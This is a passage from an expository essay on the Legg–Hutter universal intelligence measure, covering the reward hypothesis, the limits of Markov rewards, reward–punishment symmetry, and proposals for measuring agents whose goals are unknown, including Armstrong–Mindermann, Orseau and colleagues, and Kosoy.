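In a thread on the LessWrong forum, *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one participant defends a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, and another suggests that there may be no correct prior but still one that is right for a particular person. On that second view, two people could give an agent different scores without either being wrong. The view is coherent, but it is incompatible with the absolute scale Legg and Hutter hoped for.

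### Choosing a machine also weights goals

Each environment's program includes the rule for giving reward, so weighting the environments also weights the goals they assign. Suppose one environment rewards turning on a light, another rewards leaving it off, and an initial observation shows the agent which one it is in. On one reference machine, the "light on" program takes 2 bits and the "light off" program takes 4. On another machine, the lengths are reversed. An agent that always turns the light on earns 80% of the available reward on the first machine and 20% on the second. An agent that seeks reward earns all of it on both.

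A tester could therefore give the light-seeker a high score by choosing a machine that gives more weight to environments that reward light. This has much the same effect as replacing reward with the light-seeker's own utility function. But Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that a tester could do the same for any computable policy, including "do nothing", so a high score on a machine chosen to suit the agent is no evidence of skill.

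The confusion between beliefs and goals also affects the agent's own prior. A participant in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* notes a "certain ambiguity between the prior and the utility function", since some agents maximise the sum of prior times utility. Doubling an outcome's probability changes that sum as much as doubling its utility. AIXI with a dogmatic prior about guessing 2 would likewise play the coin game as if guessing 2 were its goal.

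## 2021–2026: what a reward can express, and how agents that ignore or avoid it score

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. If so, a measure that counts only reward might seem to leave nothing out. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis, "reward is enough", which holds that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward.

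*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) studies Sutton's hypothesis, which is about goals, rather than Silver's, which is about intelligence. It points out that if Sutton's hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is what John McCarthy called "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", then anyone who knew how to build a good enough reward-maximiser would know how to build AI. Legg and Hutter's definition would support the same argument, since it also refers to achieving goals.

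### A task that no simple reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Bob maximises whatever reward he receives, so Alice has to find one that makes him do the task she has in mind. She can only use *Markov* rewards, which depend on Bob's current state, his action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

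Suppose Bob is a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and turns left or right in each. Alice wants him to turn left in one room and right in the other, but doesn't mind which is which. She sets a reward of a for left in the kitchen, b for right in the kitchen, c for left in the hall and d for right in the hall.

| Kitchen | Hall | Reward per round trip | Acceptable to Alice? |
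|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | a + d | Yes |
| Right | Left | b + c | Yes |
| Left | Left | a + c | No |
| Right | Right | b + d | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four tie. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies each room's rewards by a fixed factor.

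This is a version of an example from Abel and colleagues, who also describe a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state consists only of the robot's position, it doesn't record which way the robot moved before. They prove that such tasks exist whether Alice specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

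Alice would have no trouble finding a reward if she accepted only one policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a reward can express any policy that picks one definite action in each state by giving 1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each action that doesn't. The difficulty arises when she accepts two policies but rejects a combination of them.

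Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will be in. Υ avoids this difficulty because each environment in the sum has its own rule for giving reward.

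### When a preference can become a reward

Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. Some Markov reward expresses these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
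3. *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

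The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles correctly. The fifth is new, and makes it possible to calculate utility one step at a time:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the rest of the history. This is ordinary discounting, except that the discount can differ from one step to another. A step that ends a game, for example, can have a γ of zero, so that nothing after it counts.

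Alice's task violates the fifth axiom. She prefers Bob to turn right in the hall if he turned left in the kitchen, and left if he turned right. Whatever she would prefer in the hall alone, at least one of the kitchen turns must reverse that preference or create one where she had none. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove a preference, but it can't reverse or create one.

Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce the same histories, so no goal in their sense could favour one over the other. This is reasonable if goals concern only what happens, but someone might also care what an agent would do in situations that never arise, such as whether a guard would be brave if a fire broke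 out.

### Rewards with a memory

The fifth axiom is unnecessary if the reward can depend on the whole history. Given a utility function u that satisfies the first four, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for step t after history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When these rewards are summed, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The total is the utility of the final history minus a constant, so an agent that maximises total reward also maximises utility. Alice can now give Bob a reward of 1 for turning right in the hall if he turned left in the kitchen, and 1 for turning left in the hall if he turned right there.

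The disadvantage is that calculating such a reward requires remembering the history. Bowling and colleagues warn that an observer with limited memory might be unable to do so. Abel and colleagues leave these rewards out of their study partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that learning from them may be impractical. They add that economists and psychologists usually use reward to mean the immediate worth of a state of affairs.

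Neither problem matters much in Legg and Hutter's theory. An environment's program can use the entire history to calculate the next percept, including the reward, so Alice's task counts towards Υ. Wyeth and Hutter also note that results relating preferences to rewards typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't hold for AIXI.

A reward can also depend on things the agent can't observe. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who sees more than the agent. For example, if only the designer can see into a locked room, she can reward the agent for keeping a lamp lit there. The agent can then learn something about the lamp from the reward.

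Defining reward as a change in utility causes one difficulty for the original measure. Utility can fall, which makes the reward negative, but Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is "never press the red button", and utility is 1 as long as the agent has obeyed it and 0 afterwards. An environment can express this by giving a reward of 1 at the start and −1 when the agent first presses the button. Without negative rewards, the total could never go down. The environment could instead give a small reward for every step of obedience, but then breaking the rule late would score higher than breaking it early, although the original utility is 0 in both cases.

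### Goals that break the other axioms

Some goals violate the first four axioms, so no reward can express them, even with perfect memory. Many of these goals limit one thing while maximising another. Suppose a taxi company wants trips to be as short as possible, provided the probability of an accident is at most 1%. The fast route takes 20 minutes with a 2% risk, the slow route takes 30 minutes with no risk, and walking takes 60 minutes with no risk. The company prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit.

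Now let a fair coin decide whether the passenger walks or takes the chosen route. With the fast route, the trip takes 40 minutes on average and has a 1% risk, which is just within the limit. With the slow route, it takes 45 minutes on average. The company now prefers the gamble with the fast route, so its preference has reversed and it violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about limits of this kind with a more abstract example.

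The company could replace its limit with a penalty. If an accident counted as 1,000 extra minutes, the fast route would average 20 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 40 minutes, and the slow route would be better with or without the coin toss. A reward can express this goal, but it isn't quite the goal the company started with. Whether that counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether something that violates the axioms can still be a goal. Bowling and colleagues state what the hypothesis requires, but don't claim to have shown that it is simply true or false. A person who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare fails the first requirement.

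Abel and colleagues had given counterexamples but no general conditions, so *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three families of tasks in more detail: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does.

### Equal weight for reward and punishment

Negative rewards make more goals expressible and change how Υ scores agents that don't seek reward. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Samuel Alexander and Hutter allow rewards from −1 to 1 and treat negative rewards as punishments. They include an environment in the measure only if every policy has a definite expected total reward between −1 and 1 in it. This excludes an environment whose rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, because the total never converges.

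Each environment has a *dual*, which is the same except that every reward has the opposite sign. Alexander and Hutter construct a reference machine on which an environment and its dual always have the same complexity, and therefore the same weight. They take any universal machine and add one bit to the beginning of each program. This bit determines whether the machine reverses the signs of the rewards. Legg and Veness had used the same technique in their AIQ test.

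Agents have duals as well. An agent's dual acts as the original would if its rewards and punishments were swapped. If the original seeks reward, its dual seeks punishment with equal skill.

Suppose going left at step k gives a reward of 2^−k and going right gives −2^−k. The dual environment reverses the signs of these rewards. No observations show the agent which of the two environments it is in. The reward-seeker below goes left first, then uses the resulting reward to choose the better direction for all later steps.

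| Agent | Environment | Dual environment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dual of the reward-seeker | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the dual environment, the reward-seeker loses 1/2 on its first step, then recovers it with 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. Its dual also goes left first, since it has no reward to react to yet. In the original environment, the dual gains 1/2, treats this as a punishment, switches to the right and loses 1/2 over the remaining steps. In the dual environment, it loses 1/2, treats this as a reward and keeps going left. If each environment has a complexity of 4 bits, the pair adds 1/16 to the reward-seeker's score, leaves the scores of the next two agents unchanged, and subtracts 1/16 from the dual's score.

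The same cancellation happens in every pair. An agent that ignores reward acts in the same way in an environment μ and in its dual μ̄, so V(π, μ̄) = −V(π, μ). The two environments have the same weight, and together they contribute

2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ) − 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ) = 0.

An agent that ignores reward therefore scores exactly 0, however well it predicts and plans. For other agents, the dual agent in the dual environment produces the same actions and observations as the original agent in the original environment, but with opposite rewards, so the dual's score is exactly minus the original's.

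Symmetry solves one problem with the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter had shown that on some machines even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. On a symmetric machine that agent must score 0, because it ignores reward. Leike and Hutter had also asked what properties a reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. Symmetry doesn't settle which machine to use, since any universal machine can be made symmetric by adding the extra bit.

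Symmetry also gives Deep Blue a score of exactly 0, the same as a random agent's, because the program chooses its moves from the position on the board and not from any reward. Alexander and Hutter suggest measuring chess intelligence with a machine on which environments involving chess have the shortest programs. But if that machine were symmetric, it would give equal weight to chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing, so Deep Blue would still score 0. A weaker chess program that could learn from its rewards whether to win or lose would score higher.

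### Why zero covers more than indifference

Agents can also score 0 on a symmetric machine without ignoring reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls an agent *self-dual* if swapping all rewards and punishments would not change its actions. Agents that ignore reward are self-dual, and so is an agent that pursues large rewards and large punishments equally.

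They prove that if a measure gives every self-dual agent a score of 0, then every agent's score must be the negative of its dual's. The proof imagines an agent that tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to act as a given agent or as its dual. Swapping rewards and punishments only switches which of the two goes with heads and which with tails, so the coin-tossing agent is self-dual and scores 0. Its score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so those scores must be negatives of each other.

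In Legg and Hutter's theory, an agent has no hidden memory to store the result of a coin toss. Alexander and colleagues therefore define a policy that infers from its own past actions which of the two agents it has been acting as. If only one agent could have taken those actions, the policy continues as that agent. They show that the policy's expected reward in every environment is exactly the average of the two agents' expected rewards.

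The same averaging applies to agents with different goals. Suppose a reward-seeker scores 0.5 on a symmetric machine, and a mixed agent acts as that reward-seeker with 80% probability and as an agent that ignores reward with 20% probability. The mixed agent scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. A slightly less skilful agent that always seeks reward could also score 0.4.

Alexander and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a score of 0 for an agent that ignores reward. That is a reasonable standard for performance at assigned goals, because an agent that earns reward only by luck should gain nothing from it on average. But using it as a standard for intelligence in general presupposes what critics of Υ dispute, because a brilliant agent with its own goal would get the same score as one that acts at random.

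### Unintelligent or only opposed?

Alexander and Hutter compare agents with negative scores to a person who gets every answer wrong on a long true-or-false test. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the person almost certainly knows the right answers and has chosen the wrong ones. They also quote Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who wanted to lie would sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise person could lie consistently.

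Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value |Υ| as a measure, which would give an agent and its dual the same score. This would fit better with Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They regard both measures as valid. Υ measures performance, and |Υ| measures an agent's ability to push its total reward consistently in either direction.

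That seems right but incomplete. An agent with a strongly negative score is probably skilful, like AIXI's twin sister. If its designers knew the score was negative, they could reverse the rewards and benefit from it as much as from its dual.

However, they might have no general way to find out. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine that gives most of its weight to one environment and its dual. The environment starts with a reward of 0.01, and the agent can then submit a program. If it does, the environment takes away 0.51, runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever stops. The total is then 0.50 if the program stops and −0.50 if it runs forever. Suppose an agent submits a program only when its first reward is positive. It submits one in the original environment but not in the dual, where its total is −0.01. Whether its overall score is positive or negative depends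 on whether the program stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether an algorithm could always determine the sign on some other symmetric machine.

Taking the absolute value also doesn't raise the score of the light-seeker, the agent that wants to turn on a light whatever the reward. If it ignores reward, it scores 0 on a symmetric machine with or without the absolute value. The change extends the measure to only one more goal, seeking punishment instead of reward. An agent that skilfully pursued reward in half of the environments by weight, and punishment in the other half, could also score 0 on both versions.

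### Having a goal and receiving one

If rewards can be negative and depend on the whole history, an environment can assign almost any goal that satisfies the first four axioms and that a program can score. This answers the first half of the objection to Υ, that reward is too narrow to represent what agents might want, but not the second half, because an agent might not want the reward it receives.

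In Abel and colleagues' setup, Alice has a goal and Bob is assumed to maximise reward. When they show that a Markov reward exists for a task, they show that Alice can get a reward-maximiser to do it. They don't consider a Bob who already has goals of his own.

Bowling and colleagues also consider goals that belong to the agent, and their theorem applies to those goals too. If the light-seeker's preferences satisfy the axioms, some reward describes them, such as 1 for each step with the light on. But this reward describes what the agent wants, and the tester may be sending a different one.

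The reward hypothesis could be true without making Υ a fair measure of every agent. It would mean that each goal has a reward suited to agents with that goal, but Υ averages over all computable ways of giving reward. A tester who knew an agent's goal could use the matching reward in every environment, but this would turn Υ into the version for a particular utility function.

### The score in *From AGI to ASI*

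In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues use the measure to discuss how AI might develop beyond the human level. They describe the Legg–Hutter score as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. A task here combines any computable environment with any computable reward rule.

The score gives them a continuous scale, so they don't need precise thresholds. They place *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is much further along the scale. As a rough guide, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Progress along the scale may not look smooth, because a real system may improve greatly at some tasks and hardly at all at others.

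On this scale, Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with the method that trains a language model, not with a trained model, and they would measure average reward over a whole lifetime of learning. The distinction matters for agents that ignore reward. A trained network that no longer changes, and that receives no reward as part of its input, ignores reward by definition. On a symmetric machine it would score exactly 0, whatever it could do. The training method that produced it responds to reward and could score much higher. (A trained language model can also respond to feedback in the text it reads, so it need not ignore reward altogether.)

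Genewein and colleagues add that the computable tasks include all computable cooperative ones, so in principle maximising the score would not lead to what other researchers have called "solipsistic superintelligence". They acknowledge that building a cooperative system in practice would take careful design of its training and tests. However, for every environment that rewards cooperation, there is another that punishes it in the same circumstances. An agent with a high score can cooperate when it is rewarded for doing so, but it might not cooperate otherwise.

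Genewein and colleagues also recognise that the set of all computable tasks may be too broad for measuring intelligence or comparing it with human intelligence. One could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", but a strict boundary would invalidate many of the guarantees that AIXI is optimal. They mention a softer alternative that makes such tasks more probable without excluding the rest, for example by choosing a different reference machine. Any such restriction adds assumptions about which tasks matter. They say that their own use of the score is "not literal", and they use it to reason about what happens as the range of relevant tasks grows.

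Narrowing the tasks would make the score more useful to people who want to know what a system could do for them. It would also change which goals earn credit, as changing the reference machine does.

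## 2018–2026: measuring an agent whose goal is unknown

If a tester knows an agent's goal, the version of Υ with that goal as its utility function measures how well the agent achieves it. With an animal, a stranger or an unfamiliar machine, the tester has to work out the goal from behaviour. The light-seeker turns on a light in each of four environments whether or not it earns a reward for doing so, and anyone who watched it for a while would guess what it wanted. Turning that kind of guess into a general method is much harder.

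### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Suppose an agent goes left in one of the four environments and right in the other three. This agent is perfect under a utility function that gives 1 to those four choices and 0 to anything else. The same construction works for any policy, and even for a stone, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 to lying on the ground. So if testers could score each agent by whichever utility function suited it best, everything would get the highest possible score. An observer could also explain odd behaviour by odd beliefs, such as a dogmatic prior.

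A contrived goal usually takes about as long to describe as the behaviour it explains. The forum post *Goals and short descriptions* considers how briefly a policy can be described. Any policy can be written as a table with an action for every situation. With 100 situations and two actions there are 2^100 tables, and most of them have no description much shorter than 100 bits. A policy produced by reinforcement learning may have a much shorter description, made up of the training algorithm and the reward rule. The post adds that every policy fits this form if the reward rule is contrived enough, but such a rule would have to contain the whole table, so the description would be no shorter. This suggests dealing with contrived goals in an obvious way, by preferring the simplest explanation of what an agent does.

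### Why a preference for simplicity isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this remedy fails for agents that make mistakes. They consider an AI system that watches a person to learn what the person wants. They model the person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The system sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the system knows the complete policy and the environment.

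Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal, and watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

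This also limits what a helper can achieve. Its *regret* is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for the person and the result it achieved. Whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with everything the person did makes the helper's regret at least half the largest regret possible.

Now add a preference for short descriptions, and suppose that the shortest program for the person's policy takes 1,000 bits. At least three absurd explanations are hardly longer than that:

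- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs this policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward function, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If the shortest description of a person's policy takes 1,000 bits, each absurd explanation might take 1,010, because it consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. No correct explanation can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. A sensible explanation, with recognisable preferences and biases, must also specify which parts of the policy are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer than the absurd ones. Even if an observer found the sensible explanation,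 they could reverse the sign of its reward function and make its planner pursue the opposite of its input. This would give an explanation of about the same length that produces the same policy, but in which the person wants the reverse.

These claims depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is the same unsolved problem that affects the universal prior.

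They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or planning that no observation can supply. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. For instance, an observer might assume that agents get what they want more often than they would by chance, and so conclude that the light-seeker wants light. The same assumption would misjudge the hopeless chess player's goal, but this mistake matters less for measuring the player's ability than for helping the player, because either reading of the goal has to account for the same lost games. The proposals below all include such an assumption.

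### Optimisation power

The oldest of them takes the goal as given. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how small a target an agent hits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts the share that are at least as good as the one that happened:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

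The second best of eight outcomes is worth log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits, and an outcome in the top millionth is worth about 20.

This avoids some of the problems with scoring agents by their own utility. Only the ranking of outcomes counts, so two light-seekers that assign different utilities to darkness get the same score. Easy goals generally score few bits, and an agent that values all outcomes equally scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the one it got.

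Counting outcomes equally makes little sense when some would happen anyway. The forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with the probability of doing at least as well by default, if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. An agent that turns on a light gets only 0.4 bits if the light would come on by itself three times out of four, but 4 bits if it would come on once in 16 times. One commenter argued that supplying these default probabilities is nearly the whole problem, since explaining why tacos are harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley already requires an account of what makes tasks hard.

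The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same skill, but the first scores far more bits. A reader of Yudkowsky's post had similarly asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in one arbitrary domain, and he defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Legg and Hutter's average over environments covers the "cross-domain" part, but they deliberately left out efficiency.

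A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include this, but utility functions have no natural zero or unit, and its results depend on arbitrary choices, such as which terrible outcomes to list.

Yudkowsky considers how to measure optimisation when the preferences are unknown, using the example of 30 coin tosses with a random-looking result. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. He argues that attributing a goal is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Stating that a mind wanted this sequence takes about 30 bits and saves about 30, so the description gets no shorter. A coin that always lands heads is regular, but "it always lands heads" is shorter than any statement about what the coin wants. On this principle, an observer should talk about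 goals only when doing so predicts events better than a mechanical description of similar length. Yudkowsky gave no formula for the principle, and added that nobody could calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems.

Another reader pointed out that an improbable outcome is not always evidence of a mind. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The right comparison is between the probability of the actual outcome if there is an optimiser and its probability if there isn't.

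### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison for whole sequences of actions. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They call a system a *device* when it is described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when it is described by the goal it pursues.

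They give three examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays go at a high level without searching through future moves. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal, winning at go, has a very short description.

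The method gives each kind of description a prior probability of one half. After some actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the goal-based hypotheses gave to those actions and M_d is the average for the device hypotheses. An agent here takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so the observer needn't know how reliable the agent is.

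Their formulas are simple enough to try on the light. Suppose an observer sees 12 choices, three in each environment, and considers two goals, light and reward. If a system takes the right action for a goal in k out of n choices, the hypothesis that it has that goal gives its actions a probability of

1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. For devices the same formula applies to each environment separately, with k as the number of times the system went left, and the four results are multiplied together.

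The light-seeker gets the light 12 times out of 12, so the light hypothesis gives its behavior a probability of 1/13. It gets the reward six times, so the reward hypothesis gives 1/12,012. The average of the two is about 0.0385. The light-seeker does the same thing every time in each environment, so treating it as a device gives (1/4)⁴, or about 0.0039.

| System | Goal-based average | Device average | Probability of being an agent |
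|---|---|---|---|
| Light-seeker | 0.0385 | 0.0039 | 91% |
| Always left | 0.00008 | 0.0039 | 2% |
| Coin-tosser | 0.00008 | 0.00005 | 63% |

The table assumes a typical coin-tosser that splits its choices two to one in every environment and gets the light six times and the reward six times. Υ gives all three systems the same score, but this method separates the light-seeker from the system that always goes left. With ten choices in each environment instead of three, the light-seeker's probability would exceed 99%.

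The coin-tosser gets 63%, so the percentage doesn't measure skill. Its behaviour fits an agent that fails half the time slightly better than it fits a device with four separate habits. An agent that always avoided the light would also get 91%, the same as the light-seeker, because the average over ε includes agents that always choose wrongly.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter moves a triangle, and the observer has to decide whether it is an agent heading for one of the balloons or a device just reacting to its surroundings. In this test, a device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, but this still allows hundreds of trillions of rules, including one that makes the triangle follow the walls. The method classed some paths as those of devices and others as those of agents.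 It could still class the triangle as an agent if its goal changed along the way, as long as such changes were rare.

The experiments used four possible goals and a known map. Orseau and colleagues also sketch a universal version, which weights all computable devices and goals by length. But a device's program can contain a planner, so any agent can be described as a device by adding the planner's length to the description. This limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the goal-based description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. Agents' planning would still go unpenalised, and then everything might look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. The result depends on which calculations the observer can make without a penalty. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

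### Credit for skill and a charge for the goal

A thermostat and a grandmaster could both have a 99% probability of being agents, so a measure of intelligence should also account for how hard their tasks are. One way is to combine the two ideas above. Each possible goal gets a score for how well the agent beats random policies at it, minus a penalty for the length of the goal's description, and the measure is the highest of these scores.

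In the light example, a policy assigns left or right to each of four observations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies. Only one of them always gets the light. The probability of picking it at random is 1/16, which corresponds to 4 bits. If "light" takes 2 bits to describe, subtracting them leaves 2 bits.

| Agent | Best goal | Policies that do as well | Credit | Charge | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
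| Light-seeker | Light | 1 of 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward-seeker | Reward | 1 of 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward-avoider | No reward | 1 of 16 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Arbitrary policy | A list of its four choices | 1 of 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | Indifference | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | Left | 1 of 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The light-seeker now does as well as the reward-seeker, and the arbitrary policy gains nothing from a goal made to measure. (A complete code would need extra bits to tell the lists apart from the short names, so the arbitrary policy would end up slightly below zero.)

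Very few policies can have a high balance. If a goal takes c bits to describe, the share of policies that get at least c + k bits of credit on it is at most 2^−(c+k), because the credit measures how rare such policies are. In any code that keeps the descriptions of goals distinct, the sum of 2^−c over all goals is at most 1. So at most 2^−k of all policies can have a balance of at least k bits, even when each uses its best goal. At most one in four can have a balance of at least 2 bits, and about one in a thousand a balance of at least 10. This removes the triviality problem, because a tailor-made goal takes as many bits to describe as it adds in credit.

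The last row is still a problem, because "always left" also follows a simple goal perfectly and gets 2 bits without looking at anything. The policy is rare if all 16 are equally likely, but that doesn't make it clever.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure that deals with this. In the version given by Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the score of a policy π is

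g(π) = max(U, M) [ min(π′) K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here U is a utility function over histories and M is a universal machine, whose universal prior stands for the agent's beliefs. The minimum covers every policy π′ whose expected utility under those beliefs is at least that of π. The score adds the length of the shortest such policy and subtracts the length of the goal and the beliefs together. In a variant closer to the table, the added term comes from the probability that a random policy does as well, with shorter policies more likely. Kosoy slightly prefers the version with the minimum because she knows that computable policies can score arbitrarily high on it.

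The policy "always left" has a very short program, so its credit is small and its score is close to 0. A contrived goal that rewards exactly what π does takes about as many bits to describe as π, so it can't produce a significant positive score. No computable policy can score much more than the length of its program, but AIXI's score is infinite because no program can match it.

The choice of reference machine matters less here than in Υ. Kosoy notes that changing the machine that measures lengths changes g by at most a constant. The measure also infers the agent's beliefs, and strange beliefs take more bits to describe. AIXI with a dogmatic prior about going left behaves like any other agent that always goes left, so it also scores near 0. The constant from changing machines can still be large compared with the scores of simple policies.

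Excluding "always left" also gives the light-seeker a low score, because its policy, "take whichever action the observation links to the light", is hardly longer than a description of its goal. If the policy took 3 bits and the goal took 2, the light-seeker would have 1 bit left. A high score requires a goal that is short to state and hard to achieve. If the light came on only after a win at chess, the rules and the goal might take a few hundred bits, while a program that plays well in a reasonable time might take a million.

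However, a short program can also play perfect chess by searching every possible game. It would run longer than the age of the universe, but K ignores running time. A commenter on Kosoy's post developed this into a general objection. A program that approximates AIXI by brute force needs only the goal, a search routine and a number that sets how long to search. If the search routine takes 1,000 bits, the program is only about 1,000 bits longer than the goal. Its score can be little more than 1,000 bits however well it performs, so some of the most capable agents would have modest scores.

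Kosoy replied that she already knew this and considered the unbounded version a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a complexity that includes computing time, as Levin's formula does in the C-test. A brute-force chess program would then be very complex, and playing well with limited computing would earn a lot of credit. This would make efficiency part of the measure, which Legg and Hutter had resisted.

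The measure also suggests a way to infer what an agent wants, by finding the utility function that gives it the highest score. Kosoy says there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, but she expects one to emerge for very capable agents. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two utility functions, those functions must be essentially equivalent. A commenter's question showed that the conjecture is false as stated. If an AI that plays go slightly changes its utility for a bad position that it never allows, its winning strategy stays the same, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the change. Kosoy agreed and suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

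This ambiguity hardly matters for measuring ability, because both utility functions would give about the same score. It matters more for her wider aim, an AI that infers a person's goals and pursues them better than the person can. Her approach is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes that agents are good at maximising expected utility. Under that assumption, it would assign a low probability to the hopeless chess player wanting to win.

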